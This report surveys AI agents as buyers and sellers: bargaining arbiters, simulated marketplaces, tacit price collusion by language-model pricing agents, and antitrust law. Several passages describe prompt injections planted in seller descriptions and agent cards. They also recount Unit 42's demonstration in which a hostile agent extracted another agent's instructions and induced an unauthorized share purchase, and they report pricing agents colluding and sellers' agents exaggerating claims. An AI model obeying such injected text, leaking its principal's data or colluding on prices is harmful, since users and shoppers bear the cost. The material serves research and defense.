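The arbiter removes several of the weaknesses seen in the experiments. An agent that gives way too easily cannot make a binding concession, and a seller's agent cannot persuade a buyer's agent to exceed its budget. A prompt injection of the kind used to win chairs in the MIT tournament could not change the price by itself. However, customers' agents can still talk to sellers' agents before the sale, so if a customer has typed her budget into the chat, her agent could leak it.

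Cognizant acknowledges other limits. The arbiter compares only prices, so it cannot trade a later departure for a discount, and any change to the request needs a new deal. Both sides would also have to trust whoever runs the arbiter. The company gives no results from real sales, so it is still unclear how many customers would accept such a system.

### Why each side gains by misreporting

The arbiter's rule is the split-the-difference auction with the list price as an upper limit, so it gives each side the same reason to shade its figure. Banning agents from filling in the numbers stops them from being too generous, but the people and firms behind them can still enter false ones. The table shows what happens to the Santa Cruz trip when they do, with gains measured against the true ceiling of $1,000 and the true floor of $910.

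| Reported ceiling | Reported floor | Price | Customer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (true) | $910 (true) | $955 | $45 | $45 |
| $920 | $910 (true) | $915 | $85 | $5 |
| $1,000 (true) | $990 | $995 | $5 | $85 |
| $920 | $990 | No deal | $0 | $0 |

Either side can gain $40 by misreporting if the other is honest, but if both misreport, they lose a deal worth $90. Like the camera's buyer, the customer has to weigh a better price against the risk of no trip. If both sides weigh this sensibly, some worthwhile trips will go unsold.

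A side can gain by misstating its patience as well as its limit. Liang and Xu varied the patience stated in each agent's instructions while keeping its principal's real cost of waiting fixed. When that cost was moderate, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if their instructions overstated their patience. The counterpart was given the same false figure in its own instructions and had no reason to doubt it, so the gain would probably be smaller in a real negotiation.

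An honest customer also reveals her ceiling, which the seller can use in later deals. With a ceiling of $1,000 and a price of $955, she can work out that the seller's floor was 2 × 955 − 1,000, or $910, and he can work out her ceiling in the same way. If she books the same trip next year, he can report a floor of $999 and collect nearly all of the surplus. The arbiter keeps the raw figures secret, but Cognizant concedes that the final price can reveal them.

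An arbiter could encourage honesty by charging the customer the seller's reported floor, $910, and giving the seller the customer's reported ceiling, $1,000. Neither could then improve its price by lying, because its own report would only affect whether the sale happens. But someone would have to supply the missing $90 on this trip, and a similar sum on every other trip. The marketplace could try to recover the money through entry fees, but Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no fees would both cover the cost and be ones every buyer and seller would willingly pay.

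A fixed price also removes the reason to lie and needs no subsidy. If the trip costs $955, the customer gains nothing by hiding her budget. Most shops already sell this way. But at that price the travel site loses any customer who would pay at most $940, even though it would have sold the trip for $910.

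## A simulated market of buying and selling agents

Most of the bargaining described so far had one buyer and one seller. A shopper who can choose among several sellers has less need to haggle, because she can turn down a poor offer for a better one. Her agent has to find the right sellers, ask what they offer and compare the answers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models do this in a simulated market where AI agents represent every buyer and seller. Nearly all of the researchers work at Microsoft.

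### How the market works

The largest version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The agents can take five actions: search the market, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay, and fetch new messages. Customers' agents search and pay, while businesses' agents answer questions and send proposals, which list items, quantities and prices. A search shows only each business's name and description, so the customer's agent has to ask about anything else. It can collect proposals from several businesses without committing to any, and the sale happens when it pays for one.

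The researchers invented all the customers and businesses, which let them work out the best purchase for every customer. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and home improvement contractors in the other. Each customer wants one to three items from a business with one or two particular features. One customer wants crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Several restaurants may sell the right dishes, but only some have the right features.

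A purchase counts as suitable only if it meets every requirement. The customer's gain, or utility, is:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 for a suitable purchase and 0 for any other, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, the value is $40, and a suitable meal at $18 gives a utility of $22. A $12 meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating she wanted has a fit of 0, so its utility is −$12. Consumer welfare, the study's main measure, is the sum of these utilities over all purchases.

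The measure exaggerates how much a missing feature matters to real diners, because someone who wanted flautas and live music would still get some value from the flautas alone. It suits contractors better, since a customer who insists on a crew with background checks may have no use for one without them.

### Good choices from a short list

For comparison, the researchers calculated how three simpler buyers and the best possible buyer would do. A buyer who knew only the menus would pick at random among the restaurants that sold the right dishes. One who also knew the prices would take the cheapest of these, and would often end up without outdoor seating. One who knew the menus and features but not the prices would pick at random among the suitable restaurants, meaning those with both the right dishes and the right features. The best possible buyer would always take the cheapest suitable restaurant.

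When the market gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* page, which summarises the study, lists Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 alongside GPT-4.1.

With an ordinary keyword search, agents had to write their own queries and page through lists of ten businesses. The leading companies' models still beat the buyer who knew only the menus and the buyer who took the cheapest meal, but not the buyer who knew the features. They were evidently better at questioning a few good candidates than at finding them. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B did badly with either kind of search. It sometimes stopped before paying, and sometimes bought far too much for no apparent reason.

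### More search results, worse purchases

Longer lists of search results reduced welfare, even though an agent can read a hundred listings in the time a person takes to read one. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of results from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives approximate totals that Microsoft published for the 100 customers. The best possible total was about $2,200, or $22 a customer.

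| Customers' model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 | 5 to 10 |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 | 5 to 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 | more than 110 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | $2,000 | $1,100 | about 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 | 10 to 15 |

For GPT-5 with 100 results, Microsoft's text gives $1,400, but its chart shows about $1,100, which fits the 44% in the paper.

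The total can fall this far because a wrong purchase is worse than none. If every meal cost $18 and an agent bought the right meal for 60 customers and the wrong one for 40, the total would be 60 × $22 − 40 × $18, or $600.

Contacting more businesses did not prevent the losses. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to every business on its list and still lost about a fifth of its welfare. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to few businesses, often ones that did not sell what the customer wanted. GPT-4.1 also wrote to few, but seems to have chosen them better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a long list leads agents into conversations with unsuitable businesses, whose proposals may then arrive first. An agent that accepts the first proposal would be more likely to buy the wrong thing.

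GPT-5 might have done better with more time to reason, and the researchers think their own design may have contributed to the effect. A marketplace that shows an agent three well-chosen results has already done much of the comparing. But the agent never sees the businesses left out, and the marketplace's operator may have its own reasons for excluding some of them.

### Fake awards and planted instructions

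Businesses in the market write their own descriptions, and any agent that finds them in a search reads them. The researchers tested five kinds of dishonest description. One claimed awards, such as a place in the Michelin guide, another included invented customer reviews, and a third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The other two were prompt injections. The milder one told customers' agents always to choose the restaurant, and the stronger one was written as an emergency alert about rivals under FBI investigation.

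Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all the manipulation attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the emergency alert, which diverted some of its payments in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B often sent every payment to the dishonest business when exposed to the injections. Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B also made extra payments to it in response to fake awards and reviews. The paper counts GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, but a caption on Microsoft's page describes it as far more vulnerable than Gemini, so its resistance is less certain.

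These results cover only text in sellers' descriptions, so they don't show whether a seller's agent could take over a buyer's agent in conversation. They also count payments rather than customers' losses. An agent that fell for a fake award may still have bought the right food at a good price.

Filtering out instructions would not remove a fake award, which looks like ordinary advertising and might fool a person too. But in this market even a genuine award adds nothing to the customer's utility, so an agent that closely followed its own instructions would ignore it.

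Sellers' agents may exaggerate without being told to. *Toolflation* (2026) simulated a market for software tools in which agents, told only to compete, rewrote the sellers' descriptions. With every model, the claims grew beyond what the tools could do. With one model, they exceeded the sellers' own evidence by so much that buyers chose by position in the list. The paper recommends that marketplaces check claims against how a tool behaves. A marketplace can check software by running it, but it would need an outside source to check a restaurant's awards.

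*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much more a shopper's agent will pay for a product because of a marketing cue. If an agent is indifferent between two identical $30 blenders, and is still indifferent when one is labeled a "bestseller" and costs $33, the label is worth $3. The agents responded to some cues and not others, in a different pattern from people. A large premium doesn't always mean that a cue is persuasive, because an agent that gives little weight to price will pay much more even for a weak cue.

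### How strong is the first-proposal bias?

Bansal and colleagues found that agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. This tendency to accept the first offer without comparing later ones is called first-proposal bias. The researchers conclude that it gives a seller's response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

Microsoft's page gives these figures for five of the models:

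| Customers' model | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third | Purchases, if there were 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 15, 0, 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 15, 0, 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% | 14, 0, 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13, 1, 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 12, 2, 1 |

Every percentage is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only 15 purchases, perhaps three in each of the study's five runs. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the third proposal only once, and its 14-fold advantage for the first proposal would have been 6.5-fold if it had chosen the third twice. A model with 15 purchases also couldn't show a 30-fold advantage, since the largest possible ratio is 14 to 1. In the least biased case, GPT-4.1 buying from contractors chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third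 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5, which is below the headline range.

The bias itself is harder to attribute to chance. An agent choosing at random among three proposals would take the first in 9 or more of 15 purchases only about 3% of the time, and the other models took the first well over 9 times.

It is less clear whether the bias harmed customers. The researchers also tested whether a business's position in the search results affected an agent's choice, using three identical businesses, and the strongest models chose each about equally often. The paper doesn't report whether the offers in the proposal test were identical too. If they were, taking the first one saved time and lost nothing. To show that agents put speed over quality, the paper would also need to report how much worse a first proposal could be before an agent turned it down. The method in *A Cue's Hidden Price* could measure this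 by raising the price of the first offer until agents stopped preferring it.

The results with short lists also suggest that agents compared options more than their bias towards the first proposal implies. With three good matches, the best models did better than choosing at random among suitable restaurants. An agent that accepted the first suitable proposal would not have done so unless the cheaper restaurants happened to answer sooner. The agents may have compared prices by text message and then asked their favourite for a proposal, in which case the first proposal would come from the business they had already chosen.

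### When a fast seller beats a better one

Suppose three suitable restaurants would charge $18, $20 and $24 for a meal worth $40 to the customer. An agent that compared all three would pay $18 and gain $22. If the restaurants answer in random order and the agent always takes the first proposal, it pays $20.67 on average and gains $19.33. If the most expensive one always answers first, the gain falls to $16. If all three charge $18, it makes no difference to the customer which one answers first.

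Sellers would also have less reason to compete on price. The $24 restaurant has no reason to cut its price as long as it answers first and the agent finds $24 acceptable. The $18 restaurant would win more orders by answering faster than by charging less. Customers would lose most in markets where prices and quality vary widely and agents ask for binding proposals before comparing options.

Sellers' agents can make a similar mistake. In one transcript from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent had an item listed at $34.99 and three buyers, who opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. It pursued only the buyer who bid $10.50, who had a budget of $25.40, and never approached one who could have paid $40.11. After training, the agent quoted the list price to all three buyers before settling on one. The experiment used nearly identical opening bids so that they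 would reveal little about the buyers' budgets, and an agent in a real market might learn more from opening bids.

### What newer models do

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) ran a similar test of order on newer models. It had 28 models choose between New York hotels, using 179 real properties. The models saw the options side by side, and saw each set again in a different order. Five small models chose the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, weighed the hotels' features. This suggests that a capable model compares offers once it has them. But because the models saw both offers from the start, the test doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would wait for a better offer that had yet to arrive.

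An agent that compares also has to decide what matters, and Bansal and colleagues' formula leaves out most of that problem, because a restaurant is either suitable or not. Hotels differ in quality, and a traveller who asks for a room under $400 has not said how much a better one is worth to her. Kireyev estimated this for each model from its choices. At a typical rate of $250 a night, the formula is:

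value of one extra review point = (weight on reviews ÷ weight on price) × $250

The extra point, on a ten-point scale, was worth $107 a night to GPT-5.4 and $500 to GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family. The exact amounts depend on how the question is asked, but the ranking of the models is more stable. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247, while Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini paid $393. A thrifty traveller could lose more through a poor choice of assistant than by accepting the first suitable offer.

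Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, tests newer models against a single seller. The buyer's agent has a private ceiling, the seller's agent has a private floor, and they have ten rounds to agree on the price of one product. The score is the buyer's share of the surplus. For the used camera with a ceiling of $80 and a floor of $50, it would be:

score = (80 − price) ÷ 30

A price of $65 would score 0.5, and a price of $79 would score 0.03.

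GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always reached a deal, but all scored at or near zero. Instructions to fight for the user's interests raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12, equivalent to $3.60 on the camera, but barely changed GPT-4.1's.

Microsoft also scored the agents' negotiating process by comparing each step with what a sensible fixed procedure would have done, such as gathering information first and opening with a price that favours the buyer. GPT-4.1 did poorly on both process and price in 95% of its negotiations. The three newer models followed a sound process but still got a poor price in roughly 90% of theirs.

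The set-up probably helped the seller. Its agent always made the first offer, set above the buyer's maximum price, and the buyer had nobody else to buy from. Gemini 3 Flash played the seller throughout and took nearly all the surplus, but as a buyer it did as badly as the other models, even with more reasoning time. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiation, two copies of it split the surplus almost evenly, so much of the result here may come from who makes the first offer and how high it is.

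### Rules that make agents wait

A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together. Bansal and colleagues did not test this rule, but Kireyev's results suggest that strong models would compare the offers and weak ones would take the first one listed. Randomizing the order would at least stop sellers from profiting from the top place. If the customer's needs are as clear-cut as in the simulated restaurants, ordinary software could discard the unsuitable offers and pick the cheapest of the rest.

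The proposals should also stay secret until the deadline. In the simulated market in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer anchored later ones, even those from agents on the other side of the market, which had no need to improve on it. So an agent that waits for more offers may still judge them all by the first one it saw.

Sealed offers bring back the problem of shading, because each seller adds a margin to its costs. Competition shrinks the margin. In the textbook case, where each seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $10 and $20 and the lowest price wins, the best price to ask is:

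price = cost + (20 − cost) ÷ number of sellers

A seller whose meal costs $14 would ask $16 against two rivals and $15 against five. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. It proposes that a platform filter out weak participants before the bidding, or enter its own models, whose bids set a minimum that others have to beat. But a platform that bids against its own users has a stake in the result, and the users would need a way to check that it hadn't seen their bids.

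Other rules remove the reason to misreport. Matching systems, which assign participants to one another based on their stated preferences, can be "strategy-proof", meaning that nobody gains by stating false ones. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that such rules worked even better with language models than with people. Some models named the system and its best strategy in their reasoning without being prompted, so they may have known it from their training data. A new rule might not work as well until someone explains it to them. The efficiency of the matches also depended heavily on the conditions.

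Collecting several offers has drawbacks too. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) considers a buyer who has time for only one round of negotiation and must contact every seller before any replies. If each seller would independently accept her price with a probability of 30%, contacting five sellers instead of one raises her chance of a deal from 30% to 83% without raising her offer. But with five, there is also a 47% chance that two or more accept, which could leave her with several commitments for a single purchase. In Bansal and colleagues' market this can't happen unless her agent pays twice, because only payment completes a sale. The sellers lose out instead if they hold a table or a crew for each request.

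A deadline also cannot improve offers based on bad estimates. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to estimate their chances of completing 93 programming tasks and how much computing each would take. The models estimated both badly, and auctions based on their estimates gave tasks to different models than auctions with full information would have. Telling the models about their earlier results improved the estimates, but only slightly narrowed the gap with full-information auctions. Unlike a restaurant's agent, which can read its price off a menu, a contractor's agent has to estimate the job, so the lowest bid may come from the agent that has misjudged it most.

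## Sellers' pricing agents and higher prices without an agreement

Competition shrinks a seller's margin when rivals each make one sealed offer and never compete again. Online shops that sell similar goods compete every day. Each can see the others' prices and change its own in seconds, and many leave this to software. Under these conditions, sellers may keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) notes that several large airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools.

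### When a high price can last

Suppose two sellers charge the same high price and share a profit of 100 each week, so each earns 50. If one of them undercuts slightly, it wins every customer and earns almost 100 that week. The other then cuts its price to cost, and neither earns anything afterwards. Let δ be the fraction that a dollar earned next week is worth today. Keeping the price high is worth

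50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 ÷ (1 − δ)

This is at least 100 when δ is at least 1/2, so holding the price pays if a seller values the next period's profit at least half as much as this period's. Most firms value next week's money almost as much as this week's. Holding the price is harder with more sellers, because each gets a smaller share of the 100. With four sellers δ must be at least 0.75, and with five at least 0.8.

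The calculation shows only that high prices can last. The competitive price is just as stable, and the theory doesn't predict which price sellers will reach. It also assumes that rivals notice a price cut at once, but they may not if agents haggle in private. A price cut wins few customers if buyers' agents take the first proposal they receive, as many did in Microsoft's simulated market.

### Two sellers run by GPT-4

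Economists had already shown that simple learning programs could arrive at high prices by trial and error, but only after long and costly training. Fish and colleagues tested whether language models, which need no such training, would also arrive at high prices. They had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion, describe how demand responded to prices or reveal that the rival was also a program. The agents could not exchange messages.

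The two products were similar but not identical, so a seller that charged slightly more than its rival kept some customers. If the prices are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each unit costs $1 to make, the first seller sells

100 × e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1)

The 1 at the end represents shoppers who buy from neither seller. At the competitive price, $1.47, neither seller can earn more by changing its price alone, and each earns $22.29 per period. At the monopoly price, $1.92, which a single owner of both firms would choose, each earns $33.75. A seller that cut its price from $1.92 to $1.65 while its rival stayed at $1.92 would earn about $41 in that period. If the rival then returned to $1.47 permanently, the cut would be profitable only if the seller valued profit in the next period at less than about 39% of the same profit now.

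The researchers ran 21 sessions with each of two sets of instructions, which differed by only a few lines. One set, the profit wording, told agents to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The other, the undercutting wording, encouraged them to try aggressive options and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". With the undercutting wording, prices averaged $1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the profit wording, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' combined profit was close to the maximum possible.

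The reminder gave the agents no new information, because agents with the profit wording also answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more. It probably worked by making undercutting more prominent. A regulator who read both sets of instructions would have had little reason to suspect the profit wording.

Fish and colleagues later added a line to the undercutting wording saying that profit now is better than profit later. In theory, caring less about the future makes undercutting more tempting, but the average price hardly moved. The line didn't specify how much better, and a mild preference for early profit would still leave the next period worth at least 39% of this one. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on DeepSeek-R1 definite time horizons. Two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price, while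 two patient ones charged 22% more.

### Did the agents fear a price war?

The agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. An automatic comparison of meaning classed 221 of these as being about avoiding one. A model's written plans may not drive its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they affected prices. They reset each session to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent set its price again. Prices rose by about $0.04 on average. When they used sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by about the same amount.

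So the plans influence prices, but $0.04 is small compared with the gap between actual and competitive prices, which was at least $0.20. However, the test measured only the next price, and a plan that an agent keeps for 300 periods could matter more.

The agents also retaliated only mildly. With the profit wording, an agent charged about $0.01 less after a period in which its rival had charged $0.10 less. If this held for larger cuts, a rival that cut its price from $1.92 to $1.65 would lower the agent's price by about $0.03 at first and $0.05 in the long run, so the rival would keep most of its gain. The high prices therefore seem to depend more on the agents' reluctance to try a cut than on any punishment for it.

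This leaves them vulnerable to a rival that cuts its prices. When the researchers paired an agent given the profit wording with one given the undercutting wording, both charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutting agent charged less than the other and earned more.

### Newer models, mixed models and more sellers

GPT-4 is long out of date, but Fish and colleagues found a similar result when they repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the profit wording. Prices averaged $1.79, 22% above the competitive level, though the sellers captured less than half of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned.

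Keppo and colleagues changed one feature of the market at a time to see what would break the pattern.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One agent and an older type of learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
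| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A short-sighted agent has more reason to undercut, and an agent that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot tell when to retaliate. The 36% for three sellers looks odd, since more sellers should make high prices harder to sustain. This may be partly because adding sellers also widens the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. In Fish and colleagues' market, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four.

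Having four sellers did not always bring prices down. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used a four-seller version of the same market and the cheapest models from four companies, with as little reasoning as each allowed. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05. The table shows how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured.

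| Models behind the four sellers | Share of extra profit captured | Average price | Sessions in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 | 16 of 20 |
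| One of each | 2% | $1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The figure for GPT is negative even though shoppers paid more than a monopolist would have charged. Prices drifted so high that the sellers lost many customers and earned less than they would have under competition.

Mixing models had no consistent effect. Sellers captured 31% of the extra profit on average in the seven mixed markets and 40% in the four single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model had the lowest prices of the mixed markets, but its difference from the single-model markets was no longer statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures.

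In markets where sellers used different models, Gemini sellers set the highest prices but earned less than the DeepSeek and Claude sellers, which charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, a Gemini seller that was newly undercut lowered its own price only 22% of the time. A firm whose agent keeps prices high may therefore be raising its rivals' profits at its own expense.

Language models can also compete on price. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and the competitive price is close to cost. Agents that chose a price every period from a full record, including the rival's prices, kept prices high. Agents that revised their pricing only every 25 periods, using summaries of their own profits, moved towards cost when they faced each other.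 Most standard learning programs also moved towards cost. The summary method needs far fewer calls to the model, so a firm that chose it to save money might also charge its customers less.

Evidence from real markets mostly predates language models. Lee cites a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits tacit collusion, but we can infer little from it about how a language model would price petrol.

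### How a shared model makes sellers act alike

Sellers who cannot talk to each other can still arrive at the same high price by using the same model. In Lee's experiment, the agents received nearly identical text, and every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Sellers using the same model probably also reacted similarly to each other's later prices, which makes it easier for them to settle on a price.

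Shared habits can hurt the sellers too. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at the opening $3.00, and each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The agents described this in their notes as a stable, cooperative arrangement.

Using the same model does not always lead sellers to high prices, as the DeepSeek markets show, and sellers using different models can reach them too. In *Institutional AI*, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, according to Lee's summary. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), several language models wrote pricing rules instead of setting prices directly. Most arrived at versions of tit-for-tat, which copies a rival's last move, with a high starting price. The model GLM-5, with reasoning switched on, produced the highest prices, above even those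 set by people.

One likely reason is that different companies train their models on much of the same writing, including textbooks on competition. Shoppers may therefore get less protection than it seems when sellers buy pricing tools from different companies. Keppo and colleagues found that differences in sellers' time horizons, data and type of program lowered prices more than differences in model size.

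The sellers in these experiments are probably more alike than real ones, because every agent has the same instructions and costs. Real shops have different rents, stock and customers. But small shops may well use the same ready-made pricing assistant with the same built-in instructions, and their owners would have no way of knowing that they share it.

### Could a shock among agents spread to everyone else?

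Tomašev and colleagues call markets where AI agents trade with each other "permeable" if events in them can affect the rest of the economy, and vice versa. They assume that, unless something changes, these markets will develop without a plan and be highly permeable. They warn that a flash crash like the one in 2010 could then spread from the agents' markets to the rest of the economy.

Shopping agents already meet the permeability condition because they spend their principals' money on real goods, but they make so few purchases that even a serious failure would do little damage for now. Sellers' pricing software is more likely to do serious damage, since human shoppers also pay the prices it sets.

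A crash also requires reactions that feed on each other. Suppose one shop's program always charges 5% more than its rival, and the rival's program matches whatever the first shop charges. The price doubles in 15 rounds, which software could complete in minutes. In ordinary retail, the price would soon be too high for anyone to buy, and a maximum price set in either program would stop the rise sooner. The flash crash was different because falling prices led other traders to sell. Something similar could happen in shopping if millions of households' agents, running on the same model, treated a price rise as a sign of shortage and all ordered extra at once.

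Lee's experiment shows that small agent markets can be unstable. Prices seldom settled in the 100 sessions where GPT ran at least one seller, and in 7 of them the average price ended up below cost. But the simulated sellers had no suppliers to pay and could not go bankrupt, so the experiment cannot show whether these problems would spread.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a separate currency for agents could help contain a crisis, but concede that a completely sealed market would be useless. A separate currency would not prevent steady overcharging, which affects people even without a crisis. If pricing agents add 22% to a $100 basket, the shopper pays $122, whichever currency her agent uses.

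### What competition law requires

Contract law determines whether the shopper has to pay that price, while competition law covers how the sellers arrived at it. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* explains that competition law has historically required some form of agreement or concerted practice between competitors. Matching a rival's public price is not enough by itself. The sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment had agreed on nothing, so they could harm shoppers without committing an offence.

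Sellers who agree on prices are not protected by having software carry out the agreement. Two sellers of celebrity posters on Amazon's UK marketplace agreed not to undercut each other and set their repricing programs to follow the agreement. When the programs malfunctioned, employees complained to each other by email. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority took action against both companies in 2016.

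Shared pricing software is harder to judge, because competitors may never contact each other directly. The leading American case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice argues that competitors fix prices when they knowingly combine private data in one algorithm and expect others to do the same, even if the algorithm only recommends a price. It wants courts to treat this as illegal without proof that prices rose. *Collusion By Code* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that a consent judgment of November 2025 bars RealPage from using real-time, granular pricing data. This settlement does not test the department's argument. A senior official has since warned of criminal prosecutions for similar conduct.

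The litigation continues. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and that a federal court let a group of states pursue claims against RealPage and three landlords. Arman Oruc, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, argues in its *Regulators Consider A New Theory On Algorithmic Coordination* that these firms did not intend to collude and merely chose a good product.

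Seattle and San Francisco have banned algorithmic pricing tools in housing, and New York has passed a similar law that opponents are challenging. A city that bans the tool presumably doesn't have to prove an agreement between landlords, but these laws don't cover a camera shop.

Two camera shops that both use GPT-5.2 would probably also fall outside the Justice Department's argument, because each would give the model its own data and neither would need to know what the other used. Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices* reports a warning from Britain's competition authority that agents which react predictably to market events can weaken competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines also address algorithmic pricing. Neither source describes a new offence that would apply without an agreement.

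Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell when one seller had less data than its rivals, which they see as support for the case against RealPage. Limiting private data would do less to lower prices in online retail, where rivals can read each other's prices on the web.

Firms could also instruct their agents not to collude, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions in Keppo and colleagues' tests. In *Institutional AI* (2026), a written prohibition did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. A regulator would learn more by running a firm's agent in a simulated market and measuring its prices. Bichler and colleagues point out that the test would have to cover the agent's model, its instructions, the data it sees and how often it sets prices. But a regulator whose powers depend on an agreement between firms could do little about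 an agent that failed the test.

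## Attacks carried in messages between agents

Agents that shop or bargain have to write to each other, which the pricing agents that kept prices high could not do. This exposes them to prompt injection, because the model receives the counterpart's messages in the same input as its principal's instructions. Developers label the parts of the input and train models to put the principal's instructions above the counterpart's, but this only makes the model less likely to obey the counterpart.

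An agent also cannot ignore every request from the other side. A buyer's agent should usually give a seller's agent the delivery address but refuse to share the buyer's bank statement, even if both requests are equally polite. The agent has to judge what the deal requires, and it may have access to the buyer's mail, files or money at the time.

### How the Agent2Agent protocol links agents

Agents from different companies need a common way to find and address each other. Google introduced an open standard for this, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in April 2025. *A2ABreak* (2026) lists the protocol's functions as finding other agents, checking who they are, handing them tasks and exchanging results. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* gives the example of a coordinating agent that consults separate agents for weather, hotels and flights, then combines their answers into one trip itinerary.

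Each agent has an "agent card" that describes its skills. Other agents' models may read the card, so a dishonest agent can put instructions for them in it, as sellers did in their descriptions in Microsoft's simulated market. Two agents can also exchange many messages and remember earlier ones, whereas an ordinary tool usually answers one request and forgets it. Companies adopted A2A quickly, but *A2ABreak* found almost no systematic research on its security.

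### A research assistant that asked too many questions

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in October 2025 how a hostile agent can exploit its conversation with another agent. The team linked two agents through the A2A protocol. One was a financial assistant that could see the user's portfolio and buy shares for her. The other, a research assistant that Unit 42 had made hostile, supplied market news.

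The user asked for her portfolio and profile, then for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which first asked a series of harmless-looking questions, as if to clarify the request. The financial assistant gradually disclosed its earlier conversation with the user, its standing instructions and its list of tools. The research assistant then delivered the news. The log contains 17 entries between the request and the final answer, but in an ordinary chat product the user would probably have seen only the news.

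In another demonstration, the research assistant sent extra "requirements" for handling the request, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares the user had not ordered. Unit 42 assumed the attacker already knew about the share-buying tool, perhaps from questions like those in the earlier demonstration.

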